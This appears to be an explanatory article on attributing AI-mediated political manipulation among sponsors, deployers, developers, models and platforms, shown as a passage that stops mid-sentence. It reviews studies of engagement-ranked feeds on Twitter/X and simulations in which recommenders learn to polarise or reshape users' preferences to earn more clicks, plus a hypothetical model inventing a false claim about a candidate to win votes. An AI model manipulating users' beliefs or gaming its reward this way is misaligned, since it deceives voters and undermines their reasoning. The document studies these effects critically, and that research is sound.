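# Who is behind AI-mediated political manipulation: the system, its deployer or its sponsor

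## What is being attributed, and to whom

AI-mediated political manipulation is influence on political views or votes that bypasses people's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, and that works through software that writes, selects or orders what people see. The software may be a recommender system, which selects and orders the posts, videos or articles each user of a platform sees, or a generative model, which produces text, images or speech on request and powers chatbots. Attribution means deciding which actor or component a political effect comes from, and whose goal it serves. A leaflet or a television spot is usually easy to attribute, since somebody wrote it and somebody paid for it. When AI is involved, a message can reach a voter in words that no person wrote, or at a scale that no person decided on, and its political effect can be the by-product of a goal unrelated to politics.

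### One message, three routes

Suppose that in the week before a local election, a voter reads on her phone that a candidate voted to close the town's hospital, when the candidate voted to keep it open. The false claim could have reached her in at least three ways.

A rival campaign may have ordered the hospital claim. In that case, its staff knew the voting record, decided to lie about it, and had a language model write forty versions of the lie for different groups of voters. Alternatively, the campaign may have given a model a list of voters and told it to write whatever would win the most support. The model then tried many messages and kept the most successful ones, and the hospital claim, which nobody at the campaign had thought of, did best. It is also possible that no campaign was involved. A resident may have misremembered the vote and posted about it, and people argued in the replies.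 The platform's recommender system, which ranks posts by how many replies they are likely to draw, then showed the post to thousands of people. We call these the ordered claim, the delegated claim and the promoted claim.

The voter reads the same words each time, but the answers to five questions differ: what caused the effect, whose objective it served, who intended it, who is morally responsible, and who is legally liable. Public argument tends to conflate these questions.

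Her false belief has many causes, including the platform's servers and the cousin who forwarded the post, and most of them had no stake in the election. An objective is narrower than a cause. It is the outcome that a person, an organisation or a trained system acts to bring about. The ordered and the delegated claim served the campaign's objective of winning, while the promoted claim served the platform's objective of drawing replies. The promoted claim also helped the rival candidate, who may never have seen it. Attribution easily goes wrong here, because someone can benefit from a message without having done anything to bring it about.

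Intent is narrower still. The staff behind the ordered claim meant to deceive, while those behind the delegated claim meant to win and did not specify how. Moral responsibility does not require intent, since a campaign may deserve blame for not reading the messages it sends out. Liability depends on what legislators and courts have decided, including whether intent matters. For example, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that United States law requires intent for market manipulation, but United Kingdom law does not. The same trading algorithm could therefore make its owner liable in the United Kingdom but not in the United States.

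When people treat effect, intention and responsibility as one question, they may make two bad inferences. They may assume that someone who benefited from a post must have planned it, or that nobody is responsible for a lie if nobody chose to tell it.

### The chain of actors

An AI-mediated attempt to sway voters involves several actors. The sponsor is the person, party, company or state that pays for or orders the persuasion campaign. A consultant often plans it, choosing target groups, themes and tools. The deployer is whoever puts an AI system to use, which may be the campaign, its consultant, or a platform that runs its own ranking. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. It may know nothing about the election, but its training choices affect whether the model will write false claims about a real candidate on request. The model writes or ranks content. The platform carries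 the message, and its recommender system largely determines how far it spreads. Users reply to the message and share it, and the recommender uses their clicks as data to predict the next reply.

These are roles, and one organisation can hold several. A company that owns a social network and also trains the chatbot that answers questions on it is developer, deployer and platform. Some roles may also be unfilled. The promoted claim has no sponsor, so an investigator who assumes there is one will keep searching or identify the wrong party. Unlike the rest of the chain, the model is neither a person nor an organisation. Saying "the model did it" may correctly describe the cause, but it leaves open which of the others should answer for the result.

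### Persuasion, coercion, manipulation

A message can change a vote without being manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, use "persuasion" narrowly, to mean open appeals to a person's capacity to deliberate and choose, through arguments or incentives that she can weigh and turn down. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. It leaves her judgment intact and even relies on it, since a threat works only on someone who understands it. Manipulation interferes with her judgment and steers it towards the manipulator's ends without her knowing.

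Lying is one of several ways to do this. True statements can also manipulate if the sender frames them misleadingly or times them for a moment of weakness. Manipulation is possible even when the sender is known. In one example from Susser and colleagues, a manager threatens to sack staff whom she has no authority to sack. They know that she is influencing them, but she still misleads them about how. Similarly, a campaign advertisement can name its sponsor and still mislead people with a false claim about a hospital.

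Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts by whether they describe it as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. It also notes a minority who doubt that any definition can cover the whole field. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, holds that philosophy still lacks a wide theory of manipulation. Attribution requires settling only whether the influence has to be hidden and whether somebody has to intend it.

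### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues draw a distinction that much of the later evidence depends on. Designers and operators may use an AI system to manipulate other people, as in a disinformation campaign. A system may also manipulate people without any designer intending it, which is the case they set out to describe. They name two ways this can happen. A model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text that contains them, and a system trained on human feedback such as approval, clicks or watch time can learn to manipulate people because doing so earns more of that feedback. The ordered claim plainly describes the first kind of manipulation, and the promoted claim describes the second. The delegated claim has elements of both, because people set the goal and a machine found the means.

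To say what such a system would have to do to count as manipulating, they use four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward (the score it learns from) during training. A recommender rewarded for replies has an incentive to make its users more inclined to reply. The strength of the incentive depends on how much power the system has over people and how far ahead it optimises, since addiction to a feed takes more than one step to develop. Researchers can map these incentives with causal diagrams. An incentive alone does not prove that a system manipulates people, because the system may never act on it if it lacks the data or training. A system without the incentive could also, in principle, manipulate people by chance.

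Carroll and colleagues use a working notion of intent for AI systems, which applies when an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about minds or moral status, and that it does not relieve designers of responsibility for the safety of what they build. The notion separates a reliable pattern from an accident, such as a covert and harmful output that a system produces once while trying things out. Formal definitions exist, but there is no consensus on how to measure intent or how much of it should count.

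Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because influence that she knows about is persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she does not. It is less clear what she has to be unaware of. Most people know that a feed ranks posts, but few could say that the hospital post rose because of the quarrel beneath it. Asking people directly helps little, because they misjudge how systems work and tend to say yes when asked.

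Harm is the hardest of the four to apply to politics. Carroll and colleagues take a definition from recent work, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires some idea of how her views would have developed otherwise. Researchers have tried to estimate such "natural shifts", but if people's views would have moved left, right or further apart on their own, treating that movement as the neutral baseline is a political judgment. Dropping harm and calling all intentional influence manipulation would avoid this problem, but it would also classify as manipulative a tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more.

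### Does anyone have to mean it?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence. They argue that people expect accident and circumstance to shape their choices, but don't expect somebody to meddle with them. They also treat manipulation as a "success concept", so influence counts as manipulation only if it affects the target's decision-making. Because such effects are hard to establish, they turn to *manipulative practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. On this account, Cambridge Analytica, the political advertising firm that claimed to tailor messages to voters' "inner demons", engaged in manipulative practices, though the extent to which they worked remains unknown.

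The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that it is enough for someone to aim to get another person to do what he wants and to be reckless about how he does it, even if he is unaware of having that aim.

Michael Klenk defines manipulation without reference to the manipulator's state of mind. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he argues against the requirement that manipulation be hidden, using cases such as a father who openly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues have an answer to such cases: if she can resist the guilt but does not, bad reasons have moved her, and if she cannot, she has been coerced. Klenk proposes in the same paper that manipulation is careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he restates carelessness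 as indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators are often far from lazy. On this view, an influence is manipulative if it has the function of producing some effect and its means were not chosen in order to show the target her reasons. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm meets both conditions, whatever its designers intended.

The three accounts imply different culprits for the hospital claim, even before anyone has looked at evidence. On all three, the ordered claim is manipulation by the campaign. With the delegated claim, nobody intended a hidden influence, so for Susser and colleagues there is strictly no manipulation, although the campaign may have engaged in a manipulative practice if it should have foreseen the lie. For Baron, the campaign manipulated if it was reckless in leaving the means open. For Klenk, the model's own selection of messages is enough to count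 as manipulation. The promoted claim is, on the first account, an honest mistake that reached many people. On Baron's, one could accuse the platform of recklessness in how it gets people to reply, but that charge concerns their attention, and the change in their politics is a side effect. On Klenk's, the recommender itself is manipulative.

The breadth of Klenk's account is a serious drawback in politics. He accepts that a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulating, and most professional campaigning selects its messages by what works. He also describes the risk of classing generative AI as manipulative too widely as an open problem. Baron's standard seems more useful for the delegated claim because it considers whether a campaign set limits, tested the output, or read it, which documents can show.

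The choice of definition can also become part of the law. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the European Union's AI law would have banned "purposefully manipulative" techniques. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed identifying these techniques by the system's incentives, its intent in the behavioural sense, and its covertness. Under that proposal, a technique can count as purposeful even if no person intended the manipulation.

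### The counterfactual test

Under any definition, attribution needs a method, and the simplest is a counterfactual test of whether the behaviour would change if one actor's goal, or one component, were different. Klenk suggests a version for his own account, comparing the method actually used with the one someone would pick to reveal reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe another, from work by Kenton and colleagues on recognising agents, where an agent is roughly a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

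| Change one thing | Ordered claim | Delegated claim | Promoted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign wants only true messages, and checks them | Disappears | Disappears | Stays |
| Another model, or a human writer, does the writing | Stays, in other words | May disappear | Stays, since a resident wrote it |
| False claims about the hospital lose votes | The campaign drops it | Disappears if the model selected it for its effect; stays if it was an error | Stays |
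| The feed no longer favours posts that draw replies | Stays, if the campaign sends it directly | Stays, if the campaign sends it directly | Reaches far fewer people |
| The platform's owner supports the other party | Stays | Stays | Stays, if the owner leaves the ranking alone |

When a campaign orders a claim from a model, the claim serves the campaign's goal and would still be made if the campaign switched models, so the model is a tool. A ranking system promotes a claim because of its ranking rule, regardless of the claim's politics. A false rumour about one candidate would spread as far as one about their opponent if it drew as many replies.

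The delegated claim depends on both the campaign's instructions and the model, and the third row of the table helps most in telling how. If the model stops making the hospital claim once the claim loses votes, it had selected the claim for its effect, and there was intent in the system in the working sense above. If the claim persists, the model had probably misread the voting record. The campaign could have prevented the falsehood in either case, so neither result clears it, but a falsehood invented to win votes and an uncorrected mistake call for different remedies.

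The test cannot rank actors or divide the blame among them when each was necessary. Suppose the delegated claim did change the voter's mind. Without the sponsor's money there would have been no campaign; without the consultant, no plan to let a model pick the messages; without the developer, no model; without the platform, no way to reach her phone; and without the cousin who vouched for the claim, she would have scrolled past it. The test gives the same result for all five. It can also miss an actor who did contribute. If the consultant had refused, a competitor might have taken the job and done the same. In that case, by the test, the consultant made no difference, even though he did the work.

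Splitting the effect into parts partly solves this problem. One can ask separately what would have had to differ for the message to favour another side, be true, or have a different reach. For the delegated claim, the answers are mainly the sponsor, the model, and whoever distributed it, respectively. This separates the causes but does not change who is to blame.

The result also depends on what replaces whatever is removed. Carroll and colleagues point out that "without the recommender" could mean posts in random order, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all, and the estimate of what the ranking contributed will differ with each. Outsiders can rarely make the changes in the table. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023, almost all popular platforms kept their recommender systems proprietary. Twitter had published parts of its algorithm, but not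 the model weights, the learned values that an auditor would most need. Companies also have little reason to help anyone show that their products manipulate people. Researchers often fall back on audits of the real system that use automated accounts instead of real users, or on laboratory studies in which real people use an imitation of the system.

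## How engagement ranking can shift political views that nobody chose to shift

In the hospital example, a ranking rule spread the promoted claim with no campaign behind it. Engagement optimisation, or ranking content by how likely users are to click, reply, share or keep watching, can move political views in two ways. It can favour divisive posts because they draw reactions now. If it optimises over long periods, it can also increase engagement by changing users so that they react more later. Evidence from real people supports the first mechanism, while the case for the second rests mostly on theory and simulation.

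### How a feed scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, has published more about its ranking than most platforms. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released the current code on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks. X's documentation (2026) records a further update on 15 May.

The software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts that the user follows and some that a retrieval system finds elsewhere on the platform. A model derived from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, then predicts how the user would react to each one, judging by her past behaviour. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists the reactions. They include liking, replying, sharing, following the writer and lingering on the post, but also negative ones such as blocking, muting, reporting and pressing "not interested".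 The software multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. A user has a 0.10 chance of liking a calm post about the hospital vote and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For an angry post on the same subject, the chances are 0.04 for a like and 0.05 for a reply. A like has a weight of 1.

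| Weight of a reply | Score of the calm post | Score of the angry post | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | Calm |
| 1.5 | 0.115 | 0.115 | Tie |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.29 | Angry |

The angry post ranks first once a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes. Negative reactions can reverse this. If the user has a 0.002 chance of pressing "not interested" on the calm post and a 0.01 chance on the angry one, then at a reply weight of 5 the calm post ranks first again when the button's weight is below −17.5. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter's 2023 formula gave negative feedback a high weight, and platforms change their weights often. A published formula is therefore accurate only for a while.

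People at the company chose the reply weight without choosing a political result. The formula has no term for party, but its outcome can still be politically uneven. If one side's supporters are quicker to reply when provoked, a high reply weight will favour the posts that provoke them.

### What Twitter showed its users, and what they wanted

Angry posts may also spread widely simply because people follow angry accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of ranking from that choice by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets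 from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order.

Twitter's ranking picked tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread). Among political tweets, the largest difference was in anger, at 0.75. After reading the ranked tweets, participants felt worse about the opposing side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08.

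Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06, but they rated the political tweets in the ranked feed lower than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform for longer. An engagement formula is based on what people do, which for politics differs from what they say they want.

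Ranking tweets by what users say they want to see does not remove the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets this way, anger and partisanship fell, but almost entirely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common, so readers are content to see some of the hostility in their feeds. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets reduced hostile content without cutting readers off from the other side. Both alternatives chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

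The audit gives good evidence that the ranking altered what people saw, and weaker evidence that it altered their politics. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they reported their feelings immediately after each tweet. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that ranking had no significant effect on general hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. Because the audit tested Twitter's ranking as a whole, it also cannot separate the effect of the reply weight from the effects of other components or of intervention by the platform's owner, which the next section examines.

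### How committed users set the ranking for others

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site so that they could control the ranking formula and see how it comes to favour extreme material. They first showed 432 people lists of ten articles in random order and recorded how they responded. Each step up the list made an article about 9 per cent more likely to attract a click, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People preferred articles from their own political side. Those with the strongest views said they would like or share about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for moderates and centrists.

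In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed with earlier visitors' activity. In the neutral version, each click earned an article one point and everybody saw the same list. In the other version, a click followed by a like or a share earned 101 points, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users each saw a list based only on their own group's activity. At the like and share rates from the first experiment, a click by someone on the far left was worth 51 points on average, compared with 31 to 41 for a click by a moderate, so the most committed users had the most influence over what the rest of their group saw.

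Compared with the neutral version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 per cent less often on centrist ones. For right-leaning users, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. The effect was largest for vaccination, while the rise in extreme clicks was not statistically significant for climate change.

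The experiment measured clicks and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed. It also introduced the reward for engagement and the separate lists together, so its results do not show how much each contributed. Simulations fitted to the participants' habits suggest that both matter and that the separate lists do more to drive left and right apart. An investigator who blames only "engagement" for such a result may therefore overlook the decision to use separate lists.

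### Facebook's 2018 change and the pressure to adapt

In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed in an update called "meaningful social interactions". According to D'Ignazi and colleagues, the update gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers, small pages and groups of people who were not friends. They interpret it as a move towards both settings combined in their experiment. The update is a plausible explanation for more divisive feeds, but results from their news site cannot show how large its effect on Facebook was.

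In the invented example, such a change would mean raising the reply weight from 1 to 5. The angry post overtakes the calm one on the day the new weight takes effect, before anyone changes what they write. Writers can then adapt. Suppose a party's press office publishes calm and angry posts and checks every evening how many people each one reached. Once the angry posts start reaching more people, the office has a reason to write more of them, even if its staff know nothing about ranking formulas. A newspaper that depends on traffic from the platform has the same reason to write angrier headlines.

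After this adaptation, the press office and the platform have both contributed to the result. The office chose the angry tone and can be held accountable for it. The platform set the ranking weight that rewarded anger, and if it lowered that weight, the office would lose its reason for preferring an angry tone. Another party in the office's place would face the same pressure, which suggests that the ranking rule, rather than any party's strategy, causes a shift across the whole political field.

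Adaptation is difficult to measure with the methods described so far. If everybody on a platform has learned to write angrier posts, the chronological feed will be angrier too, and a comparison like that of Milli and colleagues will understate the total effect of the ranking. Experiments that change the feeds of selected users also miss this effect, because parties and newspapers keep writing for users whose feeds haven't changed. The finding of no change in attitudes over three months therefore doesn't rule out a slower effect through what people publish.

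### When changing the user pays

So far, the ranking has taken its users as they are and looked for posts that suit them. A system that also counts future reactions has another way to do well. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to maximise a running total of reward. When the reward is clicks, the total has this form:

total = clicks now + γ × clicks at the next step + γ² × clicks at the step after that + …

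The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the system is myopic, meaning only the current recommendation counts. Near 1, showing a post that few people will click on can be the better choice if seeing it makes people click more often afterwards.

Causal influence diagrams help locate this possibility before anyone runs the software. They show a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to read from such a diagram what a system may have an incentive to observe or control. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something when it can raise its reward by influencing that thing. In the diagram, that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the reward.

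*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) diagrams how a news feed's recommendations can lead to reward. On one path, which designers want the system to use, a recommendation affects what the user clicks, and her clicks determine the reward. On another, a recommendation affects the user's opinions, which influence her later clicks and therefore the reward. If certain opinions make her click more, the system can gain reward by producing them.

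A diagram that leaves out the user's opinions will not show the second path. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob saw his friends in the photographs. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics, so the recommender's reward depends on something that the platform never records. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the general point that a diagram reveals control incentives correctly only if it includes the real causal links. An engineer who draws only the data that the company stores will leave out the link from opinions to clicks.

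The diagram shows that a path exists, but not whether a given system will use it. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore define two conditions. User tampering is *learnable* if the system could increase its reward by influencing the user's opinions. The system *exploits* it if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Testing the second condition requires retraining the system in that hypothetical world, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial feed but researchers can do in simulation.

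### What happens to simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, ranging from strongly left to strongly right. The recommender offered each user thirty articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. The strongly left user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side made users keener on their own side, a rule based on research into polarisation on social media.

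After training, the system treated left-leaning users in three stages. It first showed them left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half of the session, it showed them mostly left-wing articles and gained extra clicks. This can increase total clicks. Showing the strongly left user one right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, since her chance of clicking falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If twenty left-wing articles follow, the system recovers that loss once her chance of clicking on each has risen by 1.5 percentage points.

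Right-leaning users got the same treatment in reverse. The system could not increase engagement by pushing the centrist in either direction, so it gave him articles that suited his existing tastes. This pattern helps with attribution because a recommender serving one party would not push its opponents further from that party. By contrast, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) gives simulated recommenders rewards deliberately designed to encourage the manipulation of users' political beliefs, so whoever wrote those rewards chose the political effect.

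A crude rule that showed random articles for the first third of the session and then stuck to the most successful source earned about as many clicks as tampering did. Training still repeatedly produced the tampering strategy. If real users resemble the simulated ones, a company might therefore end up with a system that polarises its users even though the company would gain almost nothing from it.

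Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied how far a recommender shifts people's preferences and whether designers can limit the shift. Their simulated users begin with similar tastes and can drift towards tastes that make their choices more predictable, which makes them easier to please. A long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and a myopic one 5.71. But when the same recommendations were judged by users' original tastes, the long-horizon system scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. The long-horizon system had raised engagement by changing users' tastes to match what it showed them.

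The myopic system also shifted its users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly. A short-sighted system isn't rewarded for changing people, but it can still change them. Adding a penalty for moving users away from their initial and "natural" preferences raised the long-horizon system's score on the initial tastes to 6.21, but engagement fell to 5.28, about 30 per cent below the unpenalised system. At least in this simulation, a company could therefore reduce the effect by accepting lower engagement.

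Researchers disagree about what such a penalty should protect. Carroll and colleagues estimate natural preferences from what users would come to like if they saw random items. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that some people welcome the changes a recommender causes, and that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They propose that the system learn which preferences users want to have, but concede that it might then try to change those wishes too. The objection has force in politics, because someone who changes her mind after reading good journalism has not been wronged.

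These results all depend on assumptions about people. Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The simulations show that a system trained in the ordinary way can find and use an effective way of changing users if one exists, but not that real voters are as easy to move, or that a system running a feed with millions of users and shifting news would learn how to move them. Kasirzadeh and Evans also used a simple learning method that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, a guarantee that the larger systems in industry lack.

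### Whether deployed feeds look that far ahead

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that optimising for long-term engagement was a growing trend, and cited work by YouTube and Meta that had improved performance in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook had begun to integrate reinforcement learning. Judging by their titles, the two Facebook papers they cite concern a general software platform and controlling how often products are delivered, so neither is direct evidence about how political posts are ranked.

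X's release gives a more recent view of one feed. According to heise online, the feed scores each post by adding up the user's predicted reactions to it. This is the short-term form of ranking, because the formula has no term for how a post will alter the user's reactions next month. It does include the chance that she will follow the writer, which affects what she sees later, but this is very different from planning a sequence of posts to change her.

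A short-term formula does not quite settle the matter, because somebody has to choose the weights. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies what happens when a second process selects among learning systems that are individually short-sighted. Its simulated news site has several types of user. Seeing an article at the top increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. The recommender only learns to predict clicks. In one version, the researchers ran twenty such recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate.

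This selection made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Recommenders that happened to make their users more predictable scored well, so they were copied. The simulation included drift by design, and selection increased it only among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy. A remedy that moved learners between groups of users worked in simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

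Something similar could happen inside a company. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test versions of their ranking on different groups of users to find the one that brings people back. If one set of weights retains more users because it gradually makes them more partisan, the company may adopt it without anyone having looked at partisanship. These tests compare far fewer versions than Krueger and colleagues' procedure, so the pressure is much weaker. Still, an auditor checking whether a feed optimises over long periods has to ask how the company picks its weights as well as what the formula contains.

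In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The code release does not provide that measurement, because it includes a formula but not the learned model and test results needed to determine what happened to users. If a real feed has become more divisive, the better-supported explanation is currently that its ranking favors posts that draw reactions in the short term.

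### From incentive to objective, and from ignorance to choice

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued, which helps avoid mistaking an incentive for behaviour. An incentive in the sense used earlier is only *present*. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. A feed that ranks by predicted reactions to one post may have an incentive to make users more partisan that its training never reveals. In a feed that optimises over a long horizon, the incentive may be revealed but not pursued, for instance because the feed finds easier ways to gain clicks. The same distinctions apply to chatbots trained on user approval, which a later section covers.

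Changing users' politics is a means to a system's objective only if the system acts on the incentive to change them. Even then, the objective is engagement, so if calmer users replied more, the same training would favour making users calmer. Showing intent, in the working sense that a system selects a behaviour for its effect on an objective, therefore requires evidence of how the system behaves when that effect changes. A diagram with a path from users' politics to engagement is a reason to look for such evidence.

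The company's position is different, because people can learn of an effect they did not plan. Suppose its own test shows that a reply weight of 5 makes users more hostile to their opponents, and managers keep the weight because replies bring people back. Their objective has not changed, and they may regret the hostility, but they have decided to let an effect they never intended continue. On Baron's account of manipulation, described earlier, a charge of recklessness that once concerned only users' attention can now cover their politics too.

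A company can tolerate a political effect without wanting it. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the company would remove the hostility if engagement stayed the same. A company that would is only tolerating the hostility, while one that would refuse, perhaps because the hostility hurts a party its owner dislikes, has made the political effect one of its objectives. Real alternatives usually reduce engagement, as the penalty in Carroll and colleagues' simulation did, so a refusal may only show how much the company values replies. The most useful evidence would be dated records of what the company's tests found, which alternatives its staff proposed, and what reasons managers gave for rejecting them. Whether such knowledge also creates a legal duty to act depends on the jurisdiction, as the section on law discusses.

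## Owner interference or engagement optimisation: the evidence from X

Elon Musk took over Twitter at the end of October 2022, renamed it X the following summer, and endorsed Donald Trump for president in July 2024. Several research teams have found that the platform's ranked feed shows people more right-leaning material than an unranked feed would. Researchers have studied X more closely than most platforms, but they still cannot say how much of this tilt, if any, Musk intended. He controls the ranking and is open about his politics, but X also makes money from its users' attention, and a feed designed only to hold attention could lean the same way.

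### Three explanations and what each predicts

The first explanation is interference, in which Musk, or staff acting for him, changed the ranking to favour the politics he prefers. The second is engagement optimisation, in which the ranking formula rewards posts that draw reactions, and right-leaning accounts happen to write more of them. The third is a change in the mix of users and posts. If left-leaning people leave and right-leaning people arrive or post more, the feed will move right even if nobody changes the ranking.

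| What to look at | Owner interference | Engagement ranking | Changed mix of users and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the tilt begins | On the date of a change to the ranking | Once the platform ranks by engagement, under any owner | Gradually, as people leave and arrive |
| Left and right posts that draw equal reactions | Right-leaning posts rank higher | They rank equally | They rank equally |
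| The same user's chronological feed | Need not tilt | Need not tilt | Tilts too |
| The owner changes his politics | The tilt changes with the next intervention | The tilt stays | The tilt stays |

There is some evidence that the political mix of X's users changed after Musk bought the platform. According to King's College London's *Study examines impact of billionaires social media acquisition on political views*, liberals were substantially more likely than others to leave. The researchers regard this as a limit on an owner's power, because trying to persuade users can drive some of them away.

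The three explanations can also overlap. A model that predicts reactions learns from current users, so when liberals leave, its predictions increasingly reflect the tastes of those who stay. An owner might also keep a high reply weight because he has noticed which side it helps, in which case interference and engagement optimisation would both explain the weight.

### The tilt before Musk

Twitter's feed already favoured the right in 2020, two years before Musk bought the company. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter. The study covered tweets from 3,634 legislators'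 accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020.

The study measured amplification, meaning how much more likely a user with the ranked feed was to see a group's tweets than a user with the chronological feed. Zero per cent means ranking made no difference, and 100 per cent means it doubled the group's reach. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals, compared with 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour in the United Kingdom. Germany showed no significant difference. Ranking did not consistently favour governments or oppositions, and it generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

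When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, they no longer found a link between party and amplification. A hypothetical example shows how two parties can differ as groups even if ranking treats their members alike. Suppose a party has two politicians who reach the same 100 people on chronological feeds, and each reaches 200 on ranked feeds, an individual amplification of 100 per cent. If ranking brings each politician a different extra 100 people, the party's combined audience grows from 100 to 300, an amplification of 200 per cent. If ranking brings both the same extra 100, the combined audience grows only to 200, an amplification of 100 per cent.

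If Twitter had used a hidden rule in 2020 to raise the score of every right-wing politician, the effect should have appeared in the figures for individual politicians. It did not, which is evidence against such a rule, although individual amplification varied so widely, from below zero to 400 per cent, that a small party effect would have been hard to detect. Huszár and colleagues did not establish the cause and suggested that parties may use Twitter differently. Their figures probably understate the effect of ranking, since people with chronological feeds still see what people with ranked feeds choose to share.

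The 2020 results show that this platform can tilt rightward without Musk's involvement. The later tilt may not have the same cause, because Musk could have added to the one he inherited.

### A seven-week experiment on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether X's ranking of posts changes what users think. They ran the experiment without X's cooperation in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which tab they normally used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two. They paid participants to keep to the assigned tab for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85 per cent said they had complied always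 or most of the time.

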